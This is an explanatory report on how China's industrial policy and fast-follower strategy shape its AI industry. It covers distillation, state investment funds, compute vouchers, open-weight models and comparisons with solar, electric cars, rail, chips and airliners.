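# Industrial policy and fast-follower strategy in Chinese AI

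## What does it mean to be a fast follower in AI?

Since late 2022, a few American companies have usually been the first to reach each new level of AI ability, and Chinese companies have usually reached it some months later. The Chinese government supports its developers through industrial policy, which means using money, procurement, rules or infrastructure to build up chosen industries. But most of the leading Chinese models come from private firms, several of them start-ups founded in 2023 or later.

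In business strategy, a fast follower is a firm that lets others prove that something works and then quickly brings out its own version, often at a lower price. In AI, the proof is a model that can do what no earlier model could. The first lab to build one pays for the ideas that failed as well as the one that worked. A follower starts out knowing that the goal is reachable, which is an advantage in itself. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has broken through, others see that it can be done and put great effort into doing it too.

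Followers are trying to reach the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the contest at the frontier as largely between three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Three things that "copying" can mean

People often say that Chinese labs copy American ones. The word covers three activities that need different things from the lab doing them.

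Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A lab sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The lab needs access to the stronger model but doesn't need to know how it was built. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and Beijing rejects such accusations as baseless. The technique is ordinary. DeepSeek, for instance, distilled its own R1 model into smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

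Replication is working out independently how to build a capability that another lab has shown to be possible. The follower borrows an idea, or only the knowledge that some idea works, and does its own engineering and training. The standard example is the reasoning model, which is trained to work through long chains of steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI notes that several other labs had their own within months, and that some of them used several times less compute, the computing power used for training and running models.

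A lab needs no secrets to scale up a known design. It trains a bigger version of an architecture that everyone in the field understands, using more data and more chips. Chinese labs did a lot of this in 2026. According to the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), Chinese models began passing a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the second quarter of the year, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 then reached about three trillion.

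A single company can mix these activities or drop one of them. Huxiu describes Kimi K3 as a correction of Moonshot's earlier reliance on distillation and reinforcement learning, saying the company instead bet heavily on the size of the initial training run. It also reports that ByteDance's leadership declared an internal "no distillation" line while planning models of five to ten trillion parameters. American labs can hamper distillation by restricting who uses their models and slow replication by publishing less, but neither measure does much about scaling, which depends on chips and money. The main obstacle to scaling is American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China.

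### How developers make a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights. Developers start with random weights and feed the program text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and much of how people write code. This stage is called pre-training, and for a large model it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.

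A pretrained model can continue a piece of text but does not reliably answer a question or follow an instruction. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, makes it useful to people. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt (for example, by checking a sum or running tests on code), and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models get much of their skill this way. Distillation usually happens during post-training too, because a stronger model can write the example answers.

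Before the final training run of an AI model, researchers do hundreds of smaller runs to test whether a change to the architecture helps, which mixture of data works best, and whether an improvement at small scale holds at a larger one. According to Epoch AI, these experiments use most of the compute at AI labs. Followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If the leaders' breakthroughs simply spilled over to everyone else, one would expect followers to spend less on experiments, but any savings have not eliminated this expense.

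The last expense is serving, or inference, which means running the finished model for users. Each answer uses compute, and a chip running inference isn't available for training. So a lab with few chips has to choose between better experiments, a bigger model and more users.

### What a rival can see

Labs publish some of this work in papers and technical reports, and Chinese developers have done so fairly freely. Brookings' 2026 commentary *China is running multiple AI races* mentions Chinese reports that describe real innovations, which American AI leaders have acknowledged.

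Open weights show much more. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download a model's weights, run the model on their own machines and adapt it. Rivals can then see the model's size and architecture and test it without limit, but they cannot reconstruct the training from the weights. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out that developers seldom release the training data and code along with the weights, so many people refuse to call such models "open source". This report uses "open weights" for the same reason.

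Anyone with an account can test what a closed model does well and where it fails, even though users can reach it only through an app or a paid API. The model's price and speed are clues to what it costs to run, and so to its size. Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from.

The training recipe stays hidden, including which data the lab used and how it cleaned them, the settings of the training run, the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning, and the long record of what did not work. Some of this information leaks in both directions between Chinese and American labs when researchers talk to each other or change employers. Because most leading Chinese models have open weights and most leading American ones do not, an American lab can usually examine its Chinese rivals'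 models more closely than they can examine its own.

### Who the Chinese developers are

Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery firm Meituan. Eight developers matter most here, and five of them are young companies. *Built and Owned* (2026), by the data firm WireScreen, traces the ownership of these five through corporate filings and is the source for the figures below unless another is named.

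- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund that belongs to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who held 81.6% of the Chinese operating company in August 2026. It releases open weights.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8% of the operating company, and Tencent and Alibaba are both investors. Its first models were closed, and it began to publish weights after DeepSeek's R1, as Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* recounts.
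- Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and has been on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. A group of eight shareholders acting together controls 30.2%. Its GLM models have open weights.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, went public in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu. Its founder, Yan Junjie, keeps control through shares with extra votes, and Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder at 12.6%. It too releases open weights.
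- StepFun, also in Shanghai, is a 2023 start-up under Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft. Tencent is an investor, and Shanghai state funds joined its financing round in January 2026. It publishes open models.
- Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, one of the most widely used families of open-weight models anywhere, though Epoch AI saw signs in early 2026 that it was leaning towards closed releases.
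- Tencent, the listed company behind the WeChat messaging app, builds its own models, and one with open weights was among the five most used on the model marketplace OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).
- ByteDance, the privately held company that created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and makes the video generator Seedance. It has released some open weights but has sold its main Doubao models as a closed service.

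Several of these eight are financially linked. Tencent has invested in all five of the young companies and Alibaba in three, so both giants are financing competitors to their own models. Ownership is also changing fast. Moonshot has filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost.

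### From ChatGPT to late 2026

- **October and November 2022.** The US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and the next month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many Chinese labs answered by building on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta.
- **July 2023.** Chinese regulators issued their rules for generative AI. They had softened an extremely strict draft after scholars and companies objected, as the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes in a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy.
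- **January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, about four months after OpenAI's o1. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of value in the history of the US stock market. Other Chinese companies turned to open weights, including Baidu, whose chief executive had argued loudly for closed models.
- **January 2026.** Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong.
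- **July 2026.** Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and its weights on 27 July, dates that come from Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. On some tests it matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports.
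- **October 2026.** Moonshot upgraded Kimi again, with stronger coding and financial research. It deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), a report in a state newspaper.

### The two questions

According to DW, China's lag behind the leaders in AI has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months. *Two Loops* (2026), by researchers for the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that shared open models let Chinese labs innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. A Huxiu article goes further, saying Chinese developers are leaving the follower stage altogether.

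Epoch AI is more doubtful, mainly because of the gap in compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Replication and distillation reduce what a follower needs to spend, but Epoch AI doubts that they reduce it tenfold. Even a follower that learned a leader's complete recipe on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. A follower has a chance of overtaking the leaders only if it invents better methods faster than they do, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect that from labs with less compute. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening. His remark and Epoch AI's essay both came before Kimi K3, a strong model that is evidence against their view, though it does not settle whether the next one will arrive as quickly.

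None of the five young companies began as a state enterprise, and WireScreen found that state money generally arrived later, often through layers of investment funds. Eighteen government bodies together hold 18.1% of Moonshot's operating company, all of it indirectly. The state's share of DeepSeek was 0.28% in August 2026 and has been growing. 刘 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that DeepSeek's second funding round raised about 105.5 billion yuan, with state capital reportedly making up 27%, and that Liang kept control.

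State involvement includes chips, data centres, procurement and rules as well as shareholdings, and it sometimes runs against what developers want. When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip makers, according to Brookings. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that government support played a substantial part in the rise of Chinese open-weight models but was not the only cause. The size of its effect is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what the same firms would have done without it.

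## What does the Chinese state do for AI, and what does it want from it?

Chinese leaders set out their aims for AI in published plans. Ministries, provinces and cities then write their own measures to carry out the plans, and most of the money is distributed at that stage.

### What the plans ask for

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. It wanted China to become a major world centre of AI innovation and to use AI in factories, hospitals, transport, public administration and the armed forces. *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American think tank RAND, gives 2030 as the date by which Beijing hopes to lead the world in AI. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the goals of growth and control have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017. The balance between them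 shifts with how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are.

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, that China needed AI hardware and software that it controlled. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, treats this emphasis as fairly new, since earlier official documents still called for international cooperation.

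The founding text of AI Plus, the current national programme, is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The programme covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. The government wants "new generation" smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The smart devices include connected cars, robots, wearables, and phones and computers with AI features, so ordinary purchases of new phones could raise the rate considerably. For 2035 the State Council sets only the general aim of a smart economy and society, without a numerical target.

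AI Plus also aims to improve the supply of AI. The State Council calls for very large computing clusters, new model architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models. It wants "patient" state capital that can wait years for a return, and it encourages universities to give course credit for contributions to open-source projects.

In January 2026, the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies published a more detailed plan for factories, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027, they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models. They also want 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications for other firms to adopt by then. The agencies also hope to develop two or three companies with worldwide influence.

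In an appendix to the package, the agencies suggest that manufacturers train, fine-tune and distil models in the cloud, then run small models near the production line, where slow responses could hold up work. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, concludes that Beijing is encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy. Reuters adds that the government documents do not tell companies to distil American models. The appendix encourages distillation only mildly, listing it among routine computing tasks, and a manufacturer could follow the advice by shrinking a Chinese open-weight model.

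The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, at the end of a session that ran from 5 to 12 March 2026, according to the defence publisher Janes. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since the present wave of AI became popular and since Washington restricted advanced chips. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) notes that the plan mentions AI far more often than integrated circuits and gives computing power its own chapter, and interprets this as a shift from chip self-sufficiency towards deployment as the measure of success. However, counting mentions is a weak guide to priorities. In testimony to a US House committee, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan (2026) drew attention to the plan's call for "extraordinary measures" against American controls,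 with semiconductors as the main concern.

### The central funds

The central government's largest tool is the investment fund, which buys shares in companies. The figures below come mainly from Wang's 2026 essay *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which draws on interviews with Chinese investors. *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* is the source for who paid into the two newest chip and AI funds.

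| Fund | Started | Billion yuan | Who pays | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund", phases I and II | 2014 and 2019 | 138.7 and 204 | Chiefly the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank | Chip makers such as SMIC and YMTC, and their suppliers |
| "Big Fund", phase III | 2024 | 344 | 19 state bodies, including the finance ministry and six large state banks | Makers of AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
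| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 2025 | 60 | Phase III of the Big Fund | Young firms in compute, data, robotics and self-driving cars |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 | Set up by the state planning commission and the finance ministry | Regional funds, which pass the money on to start-ups |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because the AI fund's 60 billion yuan, a little over a sixth of phase III's capital, came out of the chip fund. The AI fund has a 13-year life and a mandate to invest early and in small firms, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Its manager is Guozhi Investment, a state-backed company in Shanghai, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025).

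English-language sources often describe the venture fund as much larger than it is. Chan's testimony puts it at $138 billion, or about a trillion yuan, which is the amount Beijing hopes the fund will attract from regional and private investors over its lifetime. The fund itself holds a tenth of that.

Provinces and cities have their own government guidance funds, which mix public and private money and invest it in technologies the state considers strategic, according to CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*. Wang reports 2,178 guidance funds, with 7.7 trillion yuan committed by the end of 2024. Technology companies received less than that, because the total includes money promised but not paid and funds for infrastructure. Nearly a quarter of the capital that guidance funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to firms classed as AI-related, a broad category.

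The state's share of venture finance has grown partly because other investors left. Deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023. By 2024, state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money going into Chinese venture funds. Founders raising yuan today will often get it from investors with direct or indirect government backing.

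### From Beijing to a start-up

The 100-billion-yuan venture fund invests in start-ups indirectly. The national fund company puts capital into three regional funds: one for Beijing and its neighbours, one for the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and one for the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Each has a registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, whose managers, typically private venture capital firms, choose the companies. Wang counts more than 25 deals so far, in AI, chips, quantum technology, drugs and other priority fields.

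Each layer adds conditions. Local officials often require a company to bring some of the investment back into the local economy, for example by opening an office or factory. These officials change posts every three to five years, so they want results before they move. Private fund managers protect themselves with redemption clauses, which appear in more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals. If the company misses a deadline for going public, or a target for revenue or valuation, it must buy back the investor's shares with interest. In about two-thirds of these cases, the founder is also personally liable. As a result, money that Beijing invests for 15 to 20 years reaches start-ups with a deadline of three to five years.

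Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, had several quiet years before MIIT published guidelines in November 2023 that described humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology. It then quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from investors including Shenzhen Capital Group, the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund, and private companies such as Meituan. Later rounds brought in funds from Beijing and Shanghai alongside Tencent and Alibaba, and Unitree has since applied to list its shares at a target valuation of 42 billion yuan. Unitree is an unusually clear example of investment following a policy signal, but we can't tell from its case how much it would have raised anyway from investors who were already excited about robots.

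### Compute vouchers

A compute voucher pays part of a company's bill for renting computing power, typically 20 to 50%, according to MERICS. Tom's Hardware's *China provides 'computing vouchers' for AI startups to train large language models*, citing the Financial Times, puts the value of a single voucher at $140,000 to $280,000.

In a city that covers half of each bill, a start-up with a $280,000 voucher can rent $560,000 worth of computing time in a data centre and pay the other $280,000 itself. If the city covers only 20%, the start-up has to run up a bill of $1.4 million to use the whole voucher. The city's subsidy makes the start-up's training run cheaper and may bring the data centre a customer it would not otherwise have had. The national policy on vouchers also aims to make use of the country's fast-growing stock of data centres.

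Local voucher budgets vary widely. Chengdu began its scheme in 2023 and later pledged 100 million yuan in vouchers for research institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. Shandong province set aside 30 million yuan for vouchers and planned another 1 billion yuan for AI infrastructure. Shenzhen was the most generous place MERICS found, with up to 500 million yuan a year across all companies. The national planning commission and other ministries wrote vouchers into a policy in December 2024, after Chengdu had tried them. The January 2026 manufacturing package encourages local governments to offer "model vouchers" as well.

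This is real help for a small firm but hardly matters to large developers. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, and Shenzhen's yearly ceiling of 500 million yuan (about $70 million) is less than half a percent of that plan's annual average.

### Laboratories, people, power and customers

Governments also pay for laboratories. The best known outside China is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city of Beijing and the science and education ministries backed in 2020 in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, had been a leading computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Shanghai AI Lab does basic research, helps write industry standards and trains researchers. According to a separate MERICS study of China's AI development, Peng Cheng Lab brings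 companies and research groups together to pool scarce computing resources for training large models. Academic and state-backed labs produce much of the talent that companies later hire, and some start-ups began inside them.

Talent policy mostly works through universities. The State Council wants AI taught at every level of education and more room for young researchers, and it supports firms that use shares and stock options to keep staff. MIIT and its partner agencies want to recruit specialists from abroad. Chinese researchers were already returning to China or staying there before these documents appeared. MERICS cites a survey of the world's elite AI researchers in which 28% of those from China worked there in 2022, up from 11% in 2019.

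The provincial governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half, according to the USCC paper, and such subsidies often go to data centres that use Chinese chips. These provinces have land and energy to spare, which is why the central government chose the west for much of "Eastern Data, Western Computing", its programme of linked computing hubs. Companies and cities did not always follow this plan. Wang counts more than 500 data-centre projects proposed in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west.

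The state is also a customer. The State Council tells officials to support AI through procurement, and the manufacturing package calls for the big centrally owned enterprises to try AI first and open their operations to large-scale trials. Officials also subsidise the use of models by helping to pay for API access and licences. Chinese developers face little foreign competition at home because the authorities banned the leading Western chatbots soon after their release. The ban costs the budget nothing, and it gave them a market of more than a billion people.

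There is no reliable total for this state support. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), another RAND study, finds that local budgets tightened after about 2021, leaving less room for outright subsidies. Beijing has since relied more on guidance funds, targeted lending, tax breaks and procurement mandates. When a state bank lends cheaply or a state-owned steelmaker buys an AI system because it has to, the bank or the steelmaker bears the cost, which never appears as government spending on AI.

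### Chips before models

MERICS researchers found that the Chinese state spends more on chips than on any other layer of the AI industry. The state leaves software frameworks, which developers use to build models, largely to big companies such as Huawei and Baidu, and gives models a favourable environment but much less direct money. The three phases of the Big Fund, the state's chip fund, total about 687 billion yuan, while the fund dedicated to AI has 60 billion, all of it from the chip fund.

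Chipmakers need state support more than software companies or model developers do, partly because a chip factory takes far more capital. They are also more exposed to foreign governments, since the United States can stop companies from selling chips or chipmaking machines to China, while the leading frameworks are open source and anyone can copy them. Model developers also had private investors and a large body of published research to build on.

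This picture dates from July 2025, and the state has since become more involved with model makers. State capital reportedly makes up 27% of DeepSeek's latest funding round, which would be about 28 billion yuan, nearly half the size of the National AI Industry Investment Fund. Chips still receive much more state money, but frontier labs now receive some too.

### How a national goal becomes local competition

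Central plans usually name priorities and leave the details to lower levels of government. A provincial leader who wants promotion has good reason to be seen acting on those priorities. When Beijing signals that a sector matters, provinces and cities rewrite the mandates of their guidance funds, private investors follow the public money, and founders start companies in that sector. Wang calls the result institutionalised herding.

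The signal on humanoid robots led quickly to many provincial action plans and dedicated funds. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups in robotics and other "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world, closed 610 funding rounds worth about 50 billion yuan. Within two years of the signal, more than 150 manufacturers had entered the humanoid robot market.

Something similar happened with language models, although ChatGPT gave the first push. By mid-2023, China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, and many of them were nearly identical. Local governments also ran their own programmes. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025, Jamestown Foundation) describes a contest in Anhui province that drew more than 300 project teams. Some winners could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in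 Anhui. Inner Mongolia held a competition the same month and opened an innovation centre alongside it.

Local competition produces many attempts at once but also a lot of duplication, which Beijing wants to reduce without losing the attempts. The planning commission has told localities to act according to local conditions. In its package, MIIT warns against "rat race" competition while encouraging local governments to hand out more vouchers.

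### Adoption or general AI?

Several American labs openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly every kind of mental work. Analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government shares that aim.

Chan's *China's AI industrial policy* (2025), which summarizes the *Full Stack* study, concludes that policymakers want a strong AI industry that can withstand sanctions and raise productivity across the economy, and that they are especially interested in robots and industrial automation. It also concludes that they are not focused on winning a race to AGI, though some companies, including DeepSeek, are. Chan told Congress much the same in 2026. *China's AI Strategy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also finds that Chinese officials are far more concerned with the near-term spread of AI than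 with a race to AGI.

Johnson reads the same history differently. He finds research goals for "general" AI models in the 2017 plan, and Xi urged scientists in a 2018 speech to venture into AI's uncharted zones. The city of Beijing promised in 2023 to explore new paths to AGI, and Shanghai launched a programme on AGI's subfields in April 2025. Johnson sees adoption and frontier research as parts of one strategy, in which adoption brings economic growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research gives China a capability that no foreign government can take away.

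Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean AGI in the American sense, or just AI with many uses. The USCC paper says that official documents use the term for widely capable systems without equating them with human intelligence. On that reading, Anhui's three-year plan for "general AI" is an ordinary plan to promote large language models. BIGAI is harder to explain that way, because its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans.

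The published targets favour Chan's side. The numerical targets in the AI Plus milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 are for devices and agents in use, and no milestone requires a Chinese model to reach or pass the frontier, though Johnson treats the milestones as proof that AGI has become a national goal. The way the state spreads computing power also looks wrong for a race, since a government set on reaching AGI first would presumably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories. *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, finds that more than 30 cities are developing such centres, and computing vouchers go to small firms.

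But Johnson has a point about where policy is heading. The State Council's call for very large computing clusters makes more sense for frontier training than for a factory's quality checks. State investors are buying into DeepSeek, whose goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, and the government still treats Alibaba as a partner. Even DiPippo and colleagues at RAND describe industrial policy under Xi as moving from catch-up towards security, self-reliance and frontier leadership, though they mean technology in general. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, calls the strategy a dual track. That is probably the fairest description, though only the adoption track has numerical targets that officials must answer for.

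### Open weights and low prices

Open weights suit a government that wants AI in every factory, because firms pay no licence fee and depend less on foreign suppliers. The 2017 plan already encouraged open-source platforms, and AI Plus and the manufacturing package both repeat the aim. The USCC paper *Two Loops* explains how this is supposed to work.

Its first loop is in software. A lab publishes a model's weights, other developers adapt the model, and their improvements become the starting point for further work. ByteDance, for instance, built a small video-captioning model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In late 2025 it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and the Qwen family had more than 100,000 derivatives there.

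The second loop runs through factories. Open models are cheap to adapt, so manufacturers can use small ones on their production lines. The cameras and sensors there produce data that isn't available on the internet, which developers can use to improve the next model. The state has tried to help by treating data as an economic asset. Since 2023, accounting rules have allowed Chinese companies to record qualifying data on their balance sheets.

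The evidence for the software loop is stronger, because anyone can count downloads and derivatives. The paper's example of the factory loop is a plant in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan a year. This shows that AI was useful in a factory, but not that the factory's data improved a model. The paper also reports obstacles, including strict data-security rules and high-quality data that Tang Jie of Zhipu calls "fragmented and scattered".

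Low prices help adoption too. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave them the same score on its index of model ability. The USCC paper attributes such gaps partly to subsidies and partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software. Wang puts more weight on competition, which cut API prices by more than 90% during what Chinese commentators called the Hundred Model War. Too many firms are competing for the home market, so they look for customers abroad. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for the first time.

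Beijing did not plan all of this in advance. The USCC paper leaves open whether China's openness is a strategic preference or a response to the shortage of chips. DeepSeek published R1 seven months before the State Council issued AI Plus, and other companies followed its example in the meantime. The government endorsed a practice that private firms had made successful, and it could withdraw its support. MERICS warned in 2025 that political backing for open models was "not a given" and mentioned reports that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely.

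In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The proposal may show the limits of the government's tolerance. It would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one purpose was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

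Weights that a company has already published would therefore stay available. But if the next strong model fell on the restricted list, its developer would need a licence to publish the weights, however simple the form, and officials could refuse one for a model they considered too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

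## How well has this kind of industrial policy worked?

Beijing had already used most of its AI policy tools in other industries, where they have a longer record. DiPippo and colleagues judge that such policies contributed meaningfully, though unevenly, to China's technological rise. China now makes well over half of the world's electric cars and dominates the manufacture of batteries and solar panels, but it still lags in advanced semiconductors, aircraft engines and specialised software. In *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) describe similarly mixed results for Made in China 2025, the manufacturing plan of 2015. They credit the plan with large gains in electric cars and communications equipment, but see lasting gaps in high-end chips, advanced aerospace and biomedicine.

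### Where China caught up and where it did not

In the 2000s, Chinese solar firms got much of the know-how they needed by importing production lines from equipment makers in Europe, the United States and Japan. State banks gave them cheap loans and local governments provided land. Most early customers were in Europe, where governments subsidised solar power. When the United States and the European Union put up trade barriers in 2012 and 2013, Beijing expanded demand at home with its own subsidies. Suntech, which had been the world's largest panel maker, defaulted on its bonds in 2013, but the industry kept growing.

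China's electric-car industry grew out of its battery industry. CATL, the country's largest battery maker and lately an investor in DeepSeek, came out of a phone-battery company owned by the Japanese group TDK. The state subsidised buyers of electric cars until the end of 2022, and for several years it favoured cars whose batteries came from an approved list of mostly Chinese makers. According to Wang, about 500 electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 of them closed once subsidies began to shrink and competition grew. The survivors had learned to build cars very cheaply. In 2025 one of them, BYD, sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

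In high-speed rail, the state was the customer. In 2004 the railway ministry invited foreign train makers to bid, on condition that they worked with Chinese manufacturers and passed on their technology. Kawasaki, Alstom and Bombardier agreed, and Siemens followed a year later. Chinese manufacturers first built versions of the foreign trains and then developed their own. China's high-speed network is now by far the longest in the world. The ministry could demand these terms because it controlled the whole market, and because several foreign firms had the technology and each risked losing the order to a rival.

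In chipmaking equipment, by contrast, state funding and eager buyers among Chinese chip factories have not yet closed the gap with foreign toolmakers. The hardest machines to make are for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. ASML also keeps improving its machines, so a Chinese firm that matched one would still be behind when the next came out.

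China also lags in airliners, even though their technology changes much more slowly. The state set up an aircraft maker, COMAC, in 2008, and state-owned airlines now fly its C919. The C919's engines come from a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. Buying engines does not teach a company how to cast turbine blades that survive extreme heat, and regulators want years of safety evidence before they approve a new aircraft.

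| Industry | Was the technology stable? | Could firms buy machines or designs that carried the know-how? | Was there a large home market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Yes | Yes, whole production lines | Not at first |
| Batteries and electric cars | Mostly, with steady improvement | Largely | Yes |
| High-speed rail | Yes | Yes, by contract | Yes, with one state buyer |
| Chipmaking equipment | No | Not the most advanced | Yes |
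| Airliners | Yes | Only in part | Yes |

In all three successes, Chinese firms could buy the know-how, either in machines or by contract. A large home market does not distinguish the successes from the failures, because both lagging industries had one and solar took off without one. Airliners lagged even though their technology was stable. DiPippo and colleagues add that policy helped most in industries where costs fall as output grows, and mainly after a technology had become commercially viable.

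Five cases are too few to prove a general rule, and the record makes industrial policy look more effective than it was because Beijing often increases its support for industries that are already doing well. Some of the successes would probably have happened with less help.

### AI models against the same conditions

The transformer, the basic design of large language models, dates from 2017, but the training methods are much less settled. Reasoning models appeared only in 2024, and the leading labs replace their best models every few months. AI developers therefore have to catch up with technology that changes faster than solar technology did.

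Published papers and open weights make know-how easier to get for AI models than for lithography machines. AI models also have several suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares concentration at each stage of AI production using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage market shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and one with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150, compared with 8,100 for the advanced packaging that AI chips need and 10,000 for leading-edge lithography.

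So many companies supply AI models that no single one can cut Chinese developers off from them, as ASML's absence cuts off chipmakers. But the index measures which models people use, and fewer companies compete to build the most capable ones. The chips that models run on also come from the most concentrated part of the supply chain, where Chinese industrial policy has had its weakest results.

China's home market for models is huge and protected, but its customers pay little. Labs therefore have a strong reason to make models cheap to run, but much less revenue to fund the next large training run.

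### Does state support help AI firms?

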